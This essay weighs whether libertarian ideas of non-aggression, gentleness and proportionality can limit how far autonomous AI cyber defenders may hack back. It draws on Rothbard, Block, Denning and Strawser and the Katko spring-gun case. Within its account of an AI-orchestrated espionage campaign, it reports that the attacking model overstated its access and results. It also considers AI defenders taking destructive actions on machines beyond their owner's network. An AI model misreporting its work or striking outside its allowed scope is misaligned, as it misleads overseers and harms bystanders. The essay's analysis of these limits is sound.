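# Hacking Back by Autonomous AI Defenders: Can the Non-Aggression Principle Limit the Force They Use?

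## The non-aggression rule and the meaning of hacking back

Hacking back means responding to an attack by acting without permission on a computer outside one's own network. A company that catches an intruder copying its files can cut the connection, which involves only its own equipment. If it then breaks into the server that received the files and deletes them there, it has hacked back. A person used to have to make that decision. An autonomous defence system is software that detects an attack, then chooses and carries out a response without a person's approval. It can decide to hack back in a fraction of a second, so somebody has to settle beforehand how much force it may use and against whom.

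The non-aggression principle, a rule from libertarian political theory, holds that force against a person or their property is legitimate only in response to someone who initiated force. It translates into a simple instruction for an AI defender: do nothing until someone attacks, then act only against the attacker. How well this works on a network depends on what counts as force there and who initiated it, and libertarians disagree about much of this even outside computing.

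### Who the initiator is

The best-known wording of the rule comes from Ayn Rand, the Russian-American novelist who called her philosophy Objectivism: "no man may initiate the use of physical force against others." Wright (2022), in *The Place of the Non–Initiation of Force Principle in Ayn Rand’s Philosophy*, interprets her principle as both banning people from starting force and giving them limited permission to answer it. The Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Retaliatory Force* (1986) limits that permission to force used "only against the man who starts its use".

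Murray Rothbard, an economist and the main theorist of libertarianism without a state, derived much the same rule from property rights. In a chapter of his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, reprinted in Mises Daily as *The Right to Self-Defense*, he argued that a man who may not defend a thing does not fully own it. The right of defence therefore comes with ownership, and it ends where the defender begins to infringe somebody else's property rights.

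The initiator is the party who first used or directly threatened force, and libertarians count intrusion into another's property as force. This needs an argument, because a burglar who walks through an unlocked door while the owner is out has not touched anyone, and neither has someone who logs in with a stolen password. The philosopher John Hospers addressed the problem in a two-part essay in Reason, *Some Problems About Punishment and the Retaliatory Use of Force*. He pointed out that if force meant only bodily force, an owner who throws out a trespasser would be the initiator. He preferred to define force as behaviour that requires another person's unwilling involvement, but found this too wide, because a man who keeps his own watch would be using force against a neighbour who covets it. He concluded that libertarians cannot say what force is until they have a theory of rights, and of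 property rights in particular.

Breaking into a computer is force because the computer belongs to someone, and the same applies to the defender's countermeasures. A defender who deletes files on a stranger's server has used force against the stranger in the same sense that the intruder used force against the defender.

### Stopping, recovering, punishing

Rand called the permitted response "retaliation", which can mean at least three things: stopping an attack under way, recovering what the attacker took, and punishing him afterwards. Long (1993), in *Punishment vs. Restitution*, separates them with examples of a break-in. If a man breaks into a house, the owner may force him out. If the man has also put the owner's radio in his knapsack, the owner may take it back, which is still defence because the man is still holding the owner's property. If he has smashed the radio, he owes its value,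 again on defensive grounds, because he remains answerable until he has restored what he destroyed.

Long rejects any force beyond what is needed to end the aggression and calls it retaliatory. He includes punishment in this category because it aims to make the criminal suffer and does nothing more to restore the victim's rights. A defence-only reading of the non-aggression principle therefore permits a defender to stop an attack and recover what was taken, but not to punish the attacker. Long concedes that libertarians who accept punishment still follow the letter of the ban on aggression, but he thinks they miss its spirit.

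Many libertarians accept force that goes beyond defence and recovery. The lawyer Stephan Kinsella (2009, in *Fraud, Restitution, and Retaliation*) argues that the true opposite of initiated force is "responsive" force, which includes defence, recovery, deterrence and revenge. He reasons that an aggressor has shown he thinks force permissible, so he cannot consistently object when the victim uses a proportionate amount on him. If he stole a painting and destroyed it, the victim may take something similar of his and destroy that. Rothbard also wanted more than recovery. In the following chapter of his book, reprinted as Mises Daily's *Punishment and Proportionality*, a thief who took $15,000 must first return it, which is recovery. As punishment, he must then pay another $15,000, because he should lose what he made his victim lose, plus something extra for the fear he caused.

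Rand (1964) also accepted punishment but did not want private individuals to carry it out. In *The Nature of Government*, she imagines a man who misses his wallet, decides that someone has robbed him, searches every house in the neighbourhood and shoots the first person who gives him a dirty look. She wanted a government to apply objective rules of evidence about whether a crime took place and who committed it. She wrote that a proper government should be "an impersonal robot, with the law as its only motive power", meaning that officials should not act on whims. Defensive software does not act on whims either, but this meets only part of her demand, because she also required proof of who committed the crime.

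The narrow reading seems safer to build into an automatic defender, partly for reasons Kinsella gives. He worries about punishing innocent people by mistake, agrees that punishment should require a higher standard of proof than restitution, and expects restitution to predominate in a free society. Software that strikes a second after an alert has no time to meet any standard of proof a court would recognise.

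Long's cases apply fairly well to a network, except for the stolen radio. An intruder logged in to a company's server is like the man in the house, and one who has wiped a database is like the man with the hammer. Data theft differs from stealing a radio because the thief takes a copy and the owner still has the original. The nearest thing to recovery is deleting the copy, but that means entering the thief's machine, and the defender cannot know how many other copies exist.

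Long's account of defence does not require the intruder to be guilty. An owner may fight off a hypnotised attacker, or remove someone whom the wind blew onto his land. By the same reasoning, when an attacker hijacks someone else's computer, the defender may shut it out even if its owner knows nothing about the attack. This reasoning does not justify wrecking it, because Long permits only force that is necessary to end the intrusion and proportionate to it.

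### How direct a threat must be

Rothbard allowed defensive force only against "an actual or directly threatened invasion" of person or property. The threat must be palpable, immediate and expressed in an overt act. A robber who pulls a gun and demands a wallet meets this test even if he doesn't fire, but a man with an angry look across the street does not. Rothbard feared the consequences of a looser standard and gave the example of Prohibition, which its supporters defended as protection against crimes that drinkers might commit. He held that in unclear cases the burden of proof falls on the person who uses defensive force.

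Hospers was less sure that anyone could live by so strict a rule. Someone who waits for the shot may be killed by it, and a mother whose neighbour comes down the fire escape every night with a knife, threatening to kill her children, will not be satisfied to hear that no crime has happened yet. He concluded that retaliation must be "to some extent anticipatory", though he disliked the conclusion. As a counterexample, he cited some psychologists' claim that they could predict, with over 95% accuracy, which children under ten would become delinquents. He thought it intolerable to lock the children up on that basis. Detection software that scores how likely a connection is to turn hostile provides similar evidence, and a high score alone would not meet Rothbard's test.

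The test is easy to apply late in a network attack but hard to apply early. Someone who logs in with stolen credentials or sends code that exploits a flaw has committed an overt act. It is less clear whether scanning a network to see which services it exposes counts as one. Attackers scan before they break in, but researchers and search engines scan too, and Rothbard said to let people carry on when an act is ambiguous. A defender can still decline to answer the scan, because doing so takes nothing from anyone.

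A defender may also hit the wrong person. Rothbard's rule was that "no force may be used against non-criminals", and he made no allowance for mistakes made in good faith. In his view, police who beat a suspect are guilty of assault if he turns out to be innocent, and a man who kills his relative's supposed murderer is himself a murderer if he chose wrongly. Rothbard did not require a victim defending himself on the spot to await a conviction, "for he knows that the criminal is invading his home", but that exemption rests on what the householder can see. Gordon (2014), in *Rothbard on Self-Defense and War*, stresses that innocent third parties keep their full protection even during a justified defence, so nobody may shoot a bystander who blocks the way to an aggressor. In the second part of the Reason essay, however, Hospers describes an innocent man under fire who can save himself only by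 shooting into a crowd, and reports that many people, including libertarians, would hold his pursuers responsible for the bystanders' deaths.

### From blocking to destruction

*Active Cyber Defense* (2017), by the computer scientist Denning and the philosopher Strawser, borrows the US military's vocabulary for air defence to classify what a network defender can do. Passive defences, such as encryption and backups, make attacks in general less effective. Active defences are direct actions against a particular threat. A firewall rule that closes an unused port is passive, but it becomes part of an active defence when a detection system rewrites the rule to block traffic the system has just found hostile. Denning and Strawser classify active defences by whether the effects stay inside the defender's network, whether the owner of the affected network consents, what kind of effect the defence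 has, and how far it runs without people. The kinds of effect are sharing information about a threat, collecting such information, blocking the threat, and neutralising its source, which they call preemptive.

The least forceful response to an attack is blocking. The defender drops the attacker's data packets, ends his session or locks the account he is using. This usually harms nobody, but blocking a whole address can also stop legitimate traffic from that address, including, in a bad case, traffic that matters to a hospital or a power plant.

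A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake service or machine that only an intruder has reason to use. It draws the intruder into an isolated system where the defender can watch him. As long as the defender only watches, everything takes place on the defender's property.

Defenders begin to act outside their own systems when they trace an attack, meaning they try to find out where it comes from. Tracing starts with the defender's own logs and with requests to internet providers or the police, but it can extend to entering the attacker's computer. In 2011 the government of Georgia found that malware had infected 300 to 400 computers in key agencies and was searching them for documents with words such as "NATO" and "CIA". Blocking did not discourage the intruder, so officials let him infect one more machine, where they had left an archive titled "Georgian-NATO Agreement" with spyware inside. He downloaded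 it, and the spyware switched on his webcam, sent back pictures of him and searched his computer for documents. Denning and Strawser class this as a noncooperative counterstrike, but add that the man had helped to bring it on himself by stealing the file. It was hacking back under the definition used here because the spyware ran on his computer, even though the bait sat on a Georgian government one.

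Disabling a remote machine, or the hostile program on it, comes next. In April 2011 the FBI, the US Justice Department and a non-profit organisation, the Internet Systems Consortium, used a court order to take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of more than two million infected computers. When an infected computer contacted the new servers for instructions, it received a command to stop the malware. The malware restarted after every reboot and received the same command again. The government chose not to delete it from people's computers, partly for fear of damaging them.

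The most extreme form of hacking back is destruction, which means wiping the data on a remote machine or making the machine unusable. Neither the Georgian operation nor the Coreflood operation did this.

Denning and Strawser doubt that defenders need the stronger measures. A victim can stop an attack by blocking packets, removing malware and fixing the flaw that let the attacker in, so "for purely defensive purposes, hacking back is not usually necessary." Hacking back mainly helps to identify the attacker or put him out of action, and they would leave both to governments. They count retaliation for a past attack as offence. They work from just war theory and never mention the non-aggression principle, but Long also sets their two conditions for defensive harm, that it be necessary and proportionate.

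Denning and Strawser disagree with Rothbard about innocent owners. They think shutting down an attack may be permissible even if it also shuts down a bystander's hijacked computer, because the harm is temporary, affects property and can be compensated later. Rothbard's rule has no such exception. A libertarian defending the Coreflood operation would do better to argue that the owners would have agreed to it if asked, since Long lets a rescuer act on presumed consent when time is short. That argument covers sending a stop command, but it would be hard to extend to wiping a disk.

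All the stronger responses depend on knowing whose machine is at the other end, and a defender usually has only an IP address, the number that networks use to route data to and from a connection. Every packet carries a sender address. If two machines have exchanged data in both directions, the address shows where the replies went, and the provider that assigned it can often match it to the customer who had it at a given time. In the Coreflood case, the FBI gave providers the addresses of infected machines so that they could notify their customers. An address does not show who was using the machine, or whether anyone was. A whole household or office may share one, and the sender of one-way traffic can forge it. Even a genuine address may belong to another victim, since most attacks, as Denning and Strawser note, come through machines that attackers have already broken into.

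### The position in US law

The main American computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030), contains no exception for victims who strike back. It makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and so obtain information from any "protected computer", a term that covers practically every machine on the internet. It is also an offence to intentionally damage such a computer without authorisation by sending code or a command, or to break into one and recklessly damage it. A defender who traces an attack by entering a remote machine therefore risks committing the access offence, and one who disables or destroys the machine risks committing the damage offences.

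None of these provisions depends on who attacked first, which is the only initial test under the non-aggression principle. The relevant authorisation is from whoever controls the machine. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not a private company's counterattack. The US Department of Justice's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2015) therefore advises victims not to access, damage or impair a system that appears to be involved in an attack. Mondaq's *Department Of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance On Cyber Incidents* quotes the reason: "[r]egardless of motive, doing so is likely illegal." This was the ordinary position when a presidential memorandum of August 2026 took up the idea of licensed private strikes.

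### Attack and defence without a person

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack roughly thirty organisations. The attackers automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to Just Security's 2026 article *When AI Runs the Operations*. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the AI security firm Irregular, reports that people set the objectives, while the model scouted the targets, exploited weaknesses, moved from machine to machine and collected data. The model did this in thousands of small steps that each resembled routine security work. The Just Security article also reports that the leading models' success rate on expert-level attack exercises rose from near zero in mid-2025 to 60 percent by late that autumn.

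Defenders have similar tools. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that remember earlier alerts, widen their monitoring to related users and machines, fetch logs when something looks wrong and begin containing an intrusion in near real time. These agents are appealing partly because of a worldwide shortage of security staff, which the survey puts at close to four million. The survey also grades AI systems by autonomy from 0 to 4. Systems at the top grade plan, act and learn continuously, and the survey describes them as very high risk and hard to audit.

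The usual reason for removing people from the decision is speed. Denning and Strawser imagine an attack meant to make a power generator explode, and argue that an automatic block that arrives in time is morally better than a human decision that comes too late. They also see a role for people, because most of the incidents that American air defence pilots respond to turn out not to be hostile, and a pilot can notice that before firing. They say nobody should automate a defence if doing so would carry too great a risk of wrongful harm, even if the defence is useless without automation. Governments are still drawn to automation, and the White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises AI agents for "network defense and disruption".

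The need for speed is a strong argument for automatic blocking but a much weaker one for automatic hacking back. Blocking is quick and stops most attacks at the edge of the defender's network, which usually leaves time for a person to look at the evidence. The software's own reports may also be unreliable. In the campaign that Anthropic reported, the model's reports regularly overstated what it had done, including access it did not have, and Irregular notes that people had to step in to check, which delayed the attackers. A defending system with the same fault and no one checking it could report an attacker where there was none and act on that report.

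### Four tests

Long's conditions for legitimate force are that it answers someone else's aggression, that ending or preventing the aggression requires it, and that it is in proportion. With Rothbard's demand for an actual or directly threatened invasion made into a separate question, they give four tests for any response to an attack, whether a person or a program carries it out:

- Target: does the response strike something that is the initiator's own? A hijacked computer is not, and neither is a machine whose address the attacker forged.
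- Timing: is the attack still under way? If it is over, force can no longer count as stopping it, and the defender has to show that he is recovering something.
- Gentleness: would less force stop it? If blocking would do, nothing stronger passes.
- Proportion: does the harm match the wrong? A response can be the only one that works and still be too severe.

Rothbard's burden of proof applies to all four, so the defender must hold back when the evidence is unclear. A person can weigh that evidence during the attack, but whoever configures an autonomous system has to decide in advance what evidence will be enough, for attackers and machines that nobody has seen yet.

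## Evicting an intruder from one's own system

Much of what libertarians have written about removing trespassers comes from a dispute about abortion. Walter Block, an economist at Loyola University New Orleans, has argued since 1977 for a position he calls evictionism, which he restates in *Evictionism is Libertarian; Departurism is Not* (2011). He reasons that a woman owns her body, so an unwanted fetus is on her property without permission, even though it intends nothing, and she may remove it. He treats abortion as two acts, eviction and killing, and permits only the eviction.

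Late in pregnancy, when the fetus could survive outside the womb, evicting it no longer requires killing it. The woman may still end the pregnancy, but the fetus must come out alive, and she has to notify someone who might care for it, such as a church or an orphanage. Block admits to pro-life sentiments and hopes that medicine will keep lowering the age at which a fetus can survive, so that more evicted fetuses live. He also permits eviction before that age, even though it kills the fetus however gently a doctor does it.

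Block applies his rules for removing an unwanted fetus to other trespassers too, and he often explains them with examples involving lawns, shops and guns. This makes the rules relevant to hackers, even though a fetus is an unusual comparison.

### The lawn and the bazooka

Block's gentleness principle requires an owner to remove a trespasser in the gentlest manner that ends the trespass. The idea is nearly as old as the theory. Sadowsky (1978), in *Abortion and the Rights of the Child*, already reports Block's view that a pregnant woman must expel the fetus by a method that preserves its life, if one exists. Wisniewski (2010), in *Rejoinder to Block's Defense of Evictionism*, quotes a later version from a law review article on junk faxes and spam, which Block wrote with Kinsella and Roy Whitehead. There they call for gentleness because the fetus has no guilty intent.

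A hacker usually has guilty intent, so that reason would not protect him. Block's broader reason is that trespassers keep most of their rights, and an owner who uses more force than he needs violates those rights. In his example, if B steps on A's lawn, A may not begin by firing a bazooka at him. A must first tell B that he is trespassing, and if B leaves, the matter is over. If B refuses, A may threaten to call the police or give him a push. A may escalate further only if B fights back, and then only as far as he must to protect himself and his property.

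Block's *Rejoinder to Ayres on defense, punishment and gentleness* (2022) denies that this requires the owner to start with the gentlest means and escalate one step at a time, as Cedric Ayres had read it in a 2021 critique. If a maniac charges at someone with a knife, the victim does not have to try talking to him first. If the victim has one gun loaded with rubber bullets and another with lead, he must use the rubber bullets, but only if both guns are sure to stop the attacker. Ayres had asked how certain a victim must be that the gentler means will work. Block answers 100 percent, because nobody has to put himself at risk to be gentle with an attacker.

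In a footnote to *Libertarianism, Property and Rights*, Block (2026) makes the condition even stricter. The gentler means must work as well as the harsher one both during the attack and "forever afterward", so a net cannot replace a sword if the attacker will return next week. Block also excuses a victim who kills because he was too frightened or too hurried to choose.

On a network, these conditions could stop the principle from limiting force at all. A defender who blocks an intruder can never be certain that the block will hold, because the intruder can always return from another address. Read literally, Block's footnote would therefore let a defender wipe the intruder's machine without trying a block first. But wiping guarantees nothing either, since an attacker can rent another machine within minutes. The footnote also extends defence to attacks that nobody has begun, which Rothbard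 rules out by requiring an overt act. Fear and haste can't excuse excessive force by software, because its designers chose its responses months earlier, with time to deliberate.

### When nothing gentler works

Requiring the gentlest effective means puts no upper limit on force. Block holds that an owner may use lethal means if nothing gentler will remove a trespasser, so A may fire the bazooka if nothing else will get B off the lawn. Block concedes that this sounds awful "even to my own eyes and ears" but defends it.

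Most of his critics appeal to proportionality, the rule that an aggressor loses rights only to the extent that he violated another's. Rothbard illustrated it with a boy who steals a piece of bubble gum, in a passage Block quotes at length. Some libertarians held that the boy had put himself outside the law by stealing, so the shopkeeper could kill him. Rothbard thought this showed "a grotesque lack of proportion". In his view, the boy had committed a tiny violation of someone's property rights and did not forfeit his right to life, so a shopkeeper who shot him would be a far greater criminal than the boy.

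Wisniewski argues that whatever matters morally in the gentleness principle reduces to proportionality. If so, Block cannot use gentleness to condemn the bazooka and then permit a fatal eviction. A fetus that does not endanger its mother's life can do her far less physical harm than a fatal eviction does to it. Killing it is like using the bazooka on a trespasser who cannot be moved any other way. In *Response to Block on Abortion, Round Three*, Wisniewski (2011) grants that an owner need not stay gentle when gentleness would not stop the crime, but he still thinks gentleness and proportionality are much the same in substance.

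Block replies, as he does to later critics, that his critics confuse defence with punishment. He imagines an attacker who runs at someone with a hatchet, shouting that he will kill them. The victim may shoot the attacker dead. But if the attacker trips and knocks himself out before the victim fires, the police take him away, and death would not be a proportionate sentence because he never touched anyone. Block concludes that proportionality matters for punishment but not for defence.

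The example shows only that a victim may do more during an attack than a court may do afterwards. The man with the hatchet was about to take a life, so killing him in time was also proportionate. Block's better example is a woman who can stop a rape only by shooting the rapist. Rape is a lesser wrong than murder, so strict proportionality seems to require her to endure it and seek compensation later, which he calls absurd. A believer in proportionality can answer that some wrongs short of murder are grave enough to justify deadly force. This need not permit deadly force over bubble gum, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because someone has to decide which wrongs qualify.

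Block at first denied that Rothbard disagreed with him. In his reply to Ayres, he insisted that Rothbard applied proportion only to punishment. He then considered a passage in which Rothbard says that a merchant has no right to shoot a boy running off with an apple, and that lethal weapons are justified only when the victim's life is in danger. Because Rothbard had also recommended shooting looters, Block concluded that Rothbard was confused. By 2026 Block called the bubble gum example "definitive" and admitted that he had been wrong about Rothbard, but he kept his view on gentleness. His view of the boy also hardened between 2022, when he made an exception for children, and 2026, when he wrote that a shopkeeper may kill the child if there is no other way to stop the theft.

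Ayres thinks that a thief forfeits the same amount whether he is still running or already in court, so the limit on force must also apply before the trial. He also argues that a shopkeeper who may not shoot has other options, such as keeping children out of the shop beforehand or catching the thief later. And he objects that requiring gentleness gives criminals a positive right to kind treatment, when libertarians recognise only rights against interference. Block has a good answer to this last objection, which is that shooting a thief with lead bullets when rubber ones would do is interference, and it goes beyond what the thief has forfeited.

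Rothbard held that owners have a right to defend their property and that force must be proportionate. Łukasz Dominiak and Igor Wysocki of Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń argue that these principles conflict when the only effective defence is disproportionate. They would give up the idea that every property right includes a right to defend it by force. On their view, a shopkeeper who could stop a gum thief only with disproportionate force must let him go, but he keeps his title to the gum and can claim restitution.

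Block objects that the thief may hide or have no money. This objection is strong online, because victims rarely learn who attacked them, and an attacker in another country is unlikely to pay. But a victim who doesn't know whom to demand payment from also cannot be sure whose machine he is wiping.

Block also argues that if bakers cannot protect their bread, they will stop baking, and many more people will die than the one thief. This appeal to consequences is surprising from someone who calls deterrence a side benefit and rights the essence of his theory. It also exaggerates what his critics want, since a baker who may not kill a thief can still use locks, guards and the police. Similarly, a company still has passwords, backups and the power switch if it may not wipe remote machines.

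### The trespasser who is already leaving

Sean Parr accepts gentleness but thinks Block misapplies it. In *Departurism and the Libertarian Axiom of Gentleness*, Parr (2011) argues that if a non-criminal trespasser is already leaving and evicting him now would kill him, the owner must let him finish leaving. Parr believes a fetus is in this position throughout pregnancy, since gestation ends in birth. His view, which he calls departurism, therefore forbids fatal evictions in an ordinary pregnancy.

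Block replies that a fetus does nothing in order to leave, since Parr himself admits it cannot act, and that nine months is too long to count as stopping a trespass. A court would give a tenant who has stopped paying rent some time to leave, but not nine months.

Parr also imagines a host in a ninth-floor penthouse who quarrels with his guest and tells him to leave. The guest heads for the door, which will take nine minutes, and the host throws him out of the window to get rid of him sooner. Block answers that an implicit contract between host and guest rules this out, just as a customer who orders coffee without reading the menu does not owe a million dollars for it. He says a fetus can have no such contract because it did not exist when the agreement would have been made.

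The argument continued in 2025, when *Once Again, Evictionism Is Not a Solution* denied that eviction is the gentlest way to defend the woman's rights. Block answered four critics in the same journal and wrote that none had made him change "one iota" of the theory.

Departurism would not protect someone who breaks into a network on purpose, but some intrusions are accidental. Suppose a supplier's backup program has the wrong address in its settings and is writing to a company's server. It will finish in two minutes, and cutting it off would corrupt the supplier's only good copy. If we treat the loss of that copy as analogous to a death, Parr would make the company wait. Block might well agree, because he accepts the maxim that the law ignores trifles, and two minutes of disk space is a trifle. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that enters the wrong system by mistake.

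### Where the two principles disagree

Gentleness and proportionality differ when only a harsh remedy can stop a small wrong. If shooting is the only way to save bubble gum from a thief, gentleness permits it but proportionality does not.

Gentleness and proportionality also differ when a mild defence would stop a grave wrong. If a net and a sword would both permanently stop a would-be murderer, gentleness requires the net. Proportionality alone allows the sword, because the attacker has forfeited enough of his rights to justify it, and Ayres thinks it wrong to make a victim choose the milder of two proportionate defences. Long held that defensive force must be both necessary and proportionate, which rules out the sword as well as the shot in the shop.

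A rule that required both gentleness and proportion would be stricter than Block's or Rothbard's alone, which seems right for an automatic defender. If the rule required only gentleness, the defender could do any amount of damage once milder measures had failed, and software can easily classify them as failed too soon. A rule of proportion alone would let it damage a machine it had no need to touch.

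### What lethal means for a program

Applying Block's distinction between evicting and killing to computers requires deciding what each term means there. Killing could mean deleting the intruding program, ruining the machine it runs on, or harming people who depend on that machine.

Deleting the program is the most literal reading, but a program is not a person with a right to keep running. Dominiak and Wysocki (2025) help explain why this matters in *Evictionism and Duties of the Fetus*, where they object to Block that nobody can violate a right without having a duty to respect it. A fetus cannot act or respond to reasons, they argue, so it has no duties and cannot forfeit its rights by trespassing. They compare giving it duties to the medieval practice of putting animals on trial. In his 2025 rejoinder, as they quote it, Block calls the fetus a duty-bearer in one place and denies that it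 is one in another. He maintains that someone in a coma can trespass without being guilty of anything.

The difficulty doesn't arise with a program, which has no duties and no rights to forfeit. An owner who finds one on his disk can delete it without first deciding whether it is guilty. Whoever sent it had the duty to keep out, and deletion does the sender very little harm, since he can install another copy. A careful defender would save a copy for evidence before deleting the program, though he doesn't owe it that.

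Ruining a machine, or the data on it, is a better counterpart to killing, because the owner permanently loses something and loses more than was necessary to end the intrusion. A destructive response ruins the data or the machine it reaches, while a non-destructive response ends the intrusion and leaves both usable. The comparison with killing is imperfect because a computer can be replaced, and sometimes data can be restored from a backup, but a life can't be. This slightly weakens the case against destruction, though destruction is still a harsh response.

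The remaining possibility is that people die. If the machine at the other end runs a pump in a hospital, shutting it down could kill a patient. The patient is not the trespasser, so even Block's permission for fatal evictions does not cover the death. A defender cannot tell from an IP address whether the machine runs a pump. Even a response that is non-destructive by the definition above may kill someone, since a patient could die while the machine is stopped for ten minutes, even if it restarts undamaged.

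Block's theory is so hard to accept because no doctor can remove a fetus early in pregnancy and keep it alive. Block hopes medical technology will change this. Computing has had the equivalent technology from the start. The owner of a computer can nearly always remove an intruder without destroying anything, because closing a connection leaves both machines as they were.

### An intruder in the file server

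Suppose someone logs in to a company's file server at night with a clerk's stolen password. He leaves a program there that begins copying customer contracts to a computer elsewhere. Suppose for now that the intruder owns that computer.

Dominiak and Wysocki quote Rothbard's distinction between tangible invasions, which interfere with the owner's use of his property, and invisible boundary crossings, such as radio waves passing through a house. Rothbard would outlaw the invisible kind only on proof of harm. The intruder is running his own program on the company's processor, so the company no longer has exclusive use of it. One could argue that he is not trespassing yet, since the contracts are still on the server and nobody in the office notices anything, but the harm will be easy to prove if a competitor gets the contracts. A stray packet that the server ignores is much more like a radio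 wave.

An autonomous defence system notices the copying and has several possible responses.

| Response | Whose machine it affects | Gentleness | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session and lock the clerk's account | The company's | Passes | Passes |
| Delete the copying program | The company's | Passes | Passes |
| Disconnect the server from the network | The company's | Passes if locking the account fails | Passes; the cost falls on the company |
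| Send the remote computer a command to stop | The intruder's | Fails while the company can cut the connection | Passes; the computer stays usable |
| Delete the stolen contracts from the remote computer | The intruder's | Doubtful; other copies may exist | Passes if it touches nothing else |
| Wipe the remote computer | The intruder's | Fails | Fails |

The responses on the company's own machines easily satisfy both principles because they take nothing from the intruder that he had a right to. The stop command is proportionate because it does him hardly any harm, but it is unnecessary because the company could disconnect him without entering his computer.

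Suppose the intruder has deleted the company's archive, which had no backup, and is still logged in. Proportionality would permit more force here, because someone who destroys another's data forfeits much of his right to his own. Wiping his computer might therefore be proportionate, but it would still fail the gentleness requirement, since ending the session would stop him just as well. Wiping would not restore the archive either, so it would be punishment, which requires proof of who he is.

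The opposite case, in which only wiping would stop a minor theft, is hard to construct because the company can always disconnect its system. It is more plausible if disconnecting is expensive. An online shop might lose a day's sales by going offline, and its owner could argue that such a costly measure is not an equal alternative to wiping the thief's computer. Block's wording gives him some support because it requires gentler means only when they protect the victim equally well. Proportionality would still rule out wiping, at least if the contracts were worth little and the remote computer held years of someone's work.

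Software can follow the gentleness principle more easily than a person facing a knife can. An engineer can rank the responses by severity and have the system try the mildest first, then check whether the copying has stopped. A failed lock usually wastes only a few seconds. If an attack is destroying files every second, the system can disconnect the server at once, which is drastic but still affects only the company. So a defender can try something mild without the certainty that Block demands.

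Proportionality is much harder to program. The system would have to compare the harm to the company with the harm to the remote computer's owner, and it would have almost no information about what that computer contains. Building the system without destructive responses avoids most of the problem, and the example suggests that a defender would lose little by doing so.

Owning the hardware does not give a defender the right to destroy everything stored on it. A hosting company owns its disks, but its customers own the data on them. If the company wipes a shared disk to remove an intruder, it also destroys the property of customers it invited in. Block's answer to the penthouse example applies to these customers, who have at least an implicit contract that their host will not delete their files because of someone else's misconduct.

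### Beyond the owner's boundary

Eviction is an attractive basis for automatic defence because the defender needs to know little about the intruder. An owner decides who may use his property, so lack of permission is enough reason to remove someone. A company can lock out whoever is using a clerk's password without learning that person's name, country or motive. If it was the clerk working late, she loses an evening's work and can have her account back in the morning.

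This authority comes from owning the place and does not appear to extend beyond it. Once A has pushed B off the lawn, the eviction is over. Nothing in Block's example allows A to follow B home and burn down his house, which would be roughly equivalent to wiping the remote computer.

The best argument for going beyond eviction is that the attack is still coming from outside. If a man stands in the road and throws stones through A's windows, A cannot evict him, because he was never on A's land, but A may surely still stop him. Block certainly thinks defence can extend beyond one's own property. He would let a victim shoot back at a gunman, even one hiding behind an innocent person, and his reasoning does not depend on who owns the ground. An intruder who types commands from another city resembles the man in the road because he too acts from outside A's property, so perhaps A may respond outside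 it as well.

This is correct as a claim about defence, but it no longer relies on eviction. A could have ordered any stranger off his lawn, but before he aims at someone, he has to know that this is the man who threw the stones. The comparison also fails for the file server because the intruder's commands, unlike a stone in flight, do nothing unless the company's server carries them out. The company can stop them all by refusing the connection at its own end, so it doesn't need to touch anything at the intruder's end.

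A flood of junk traffic fits the comparison better. The attacker sends enough data to fill the company's line to the internet, and a filter on the company's own equipment can't prevent this because it acts only after the data has crossed the line. Even then, there is usually a gentler option than striking back, because the company's internet provider can agree to discard the traffic on its own equipment before it reaches the line. If the provider could not or would not do so, a command that made the sending machines stop might pass the gentleness test, but wiping the machines would fail it as long as the command worked.

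All this assumes that the machine at the other end belongs to the attacker. Rothbard holds that defence must not violate the property rights of anyone else. Block illustrates this limit with a car thief, Jones. If Smith, the car's owner, shoots at Jones and hits a bystander, Green, Smith has committed a crime against Green. A company that locks an account on its own server does no harm to a bystander's computer, even if it is wrong about who was using the account. But before it wipes a remote machine, it has to know that the machine doesn't belong to a bystander.

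## The spring gun: force by a device in its owner's absence

A spring gun is a firearm rigged to fire when someone opens a door or trips a wire. Its owner decides in advance to shoot and is usually somewhere else when the gun fires. Judges ruled on spring guns long before anyone built an autonomous defence system, and they faced much the same question of how far an owner may leave the use of force to a device that acts without him.

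### The farmhouse bedroom

Chief Justice Moore (1971) gave the best-known American answer in *Katko v. Briney*, a decision of the Iowa Supreme Court. Bertha Briney had inherited a farmhouse in 1957, and nobody lived in it afterwards. For ten years people broke in, smashed windows and took household goods. She and her husband Edward boarded up the house and posted no-trespassing signs, and he testified that he had complained repeatedly to the sheriffs of two counties. In June 1967, three days after another break-in, they tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward said he did it "because I was mad and tired of being tormented". He aimed the gun at stomach height until Bertha suggested the legs. Nobody could see it from outside, and the Brineys put up no warning about it.

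Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, came with a friend to look for old bottles and fruit jars. They had already taken some on an earlier visit. When Katko opened the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his right leg above the ankle, including part of the shin bone. He spent 40 days in hospital, wore a cast for about a year and a brace for another, and was left with a shortened leg.

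Katko pleaded guilty to stealing goods worth less than $20 and was fined $50. He then sued the Brineys, and a local jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. His medical bills and lost wages came to less than $3,600, so most of the compensation was for pain and lasting disability. The Supreme Court upheld the award, though Moore gave no opinion on whether punitive damages were proper in such a case, because the Brineys' lawyers had not raised the point at trial.

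The trial judge had told the jury that an owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that will kill or cause great bodily injury, even against a lawbreaker. The judge allowed a spring gun only against someone who was endangering human life or committing a violent or capital felony, which did not include breaking into an empty house. Moore found these instructions correct. He added that the case did not involve defending a home and family, since the Brineys lived several miles away.

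The shotgun partly satisfies the four tests. It hit the right target, since Katko was a thief, but only by luck, because it would have fired at anyone who opened the door. The intrusion was still under way. On gentleness, Block might give the Brineys some credit for trying boards, signs and sheriffs first, but Katko got no order to leave, which is the first step in Block's own escalation. The gun clearly fails on proportion, because it injured a man's leg to protect some fruit jars. Moore also quotes an older Iowa vineyard case that contradicts Block's answer about the bazooka. The court in that case said that killing a mere trespasser outside a dwelling is murder, "though the killing be actually necessary to prevent the trespass".

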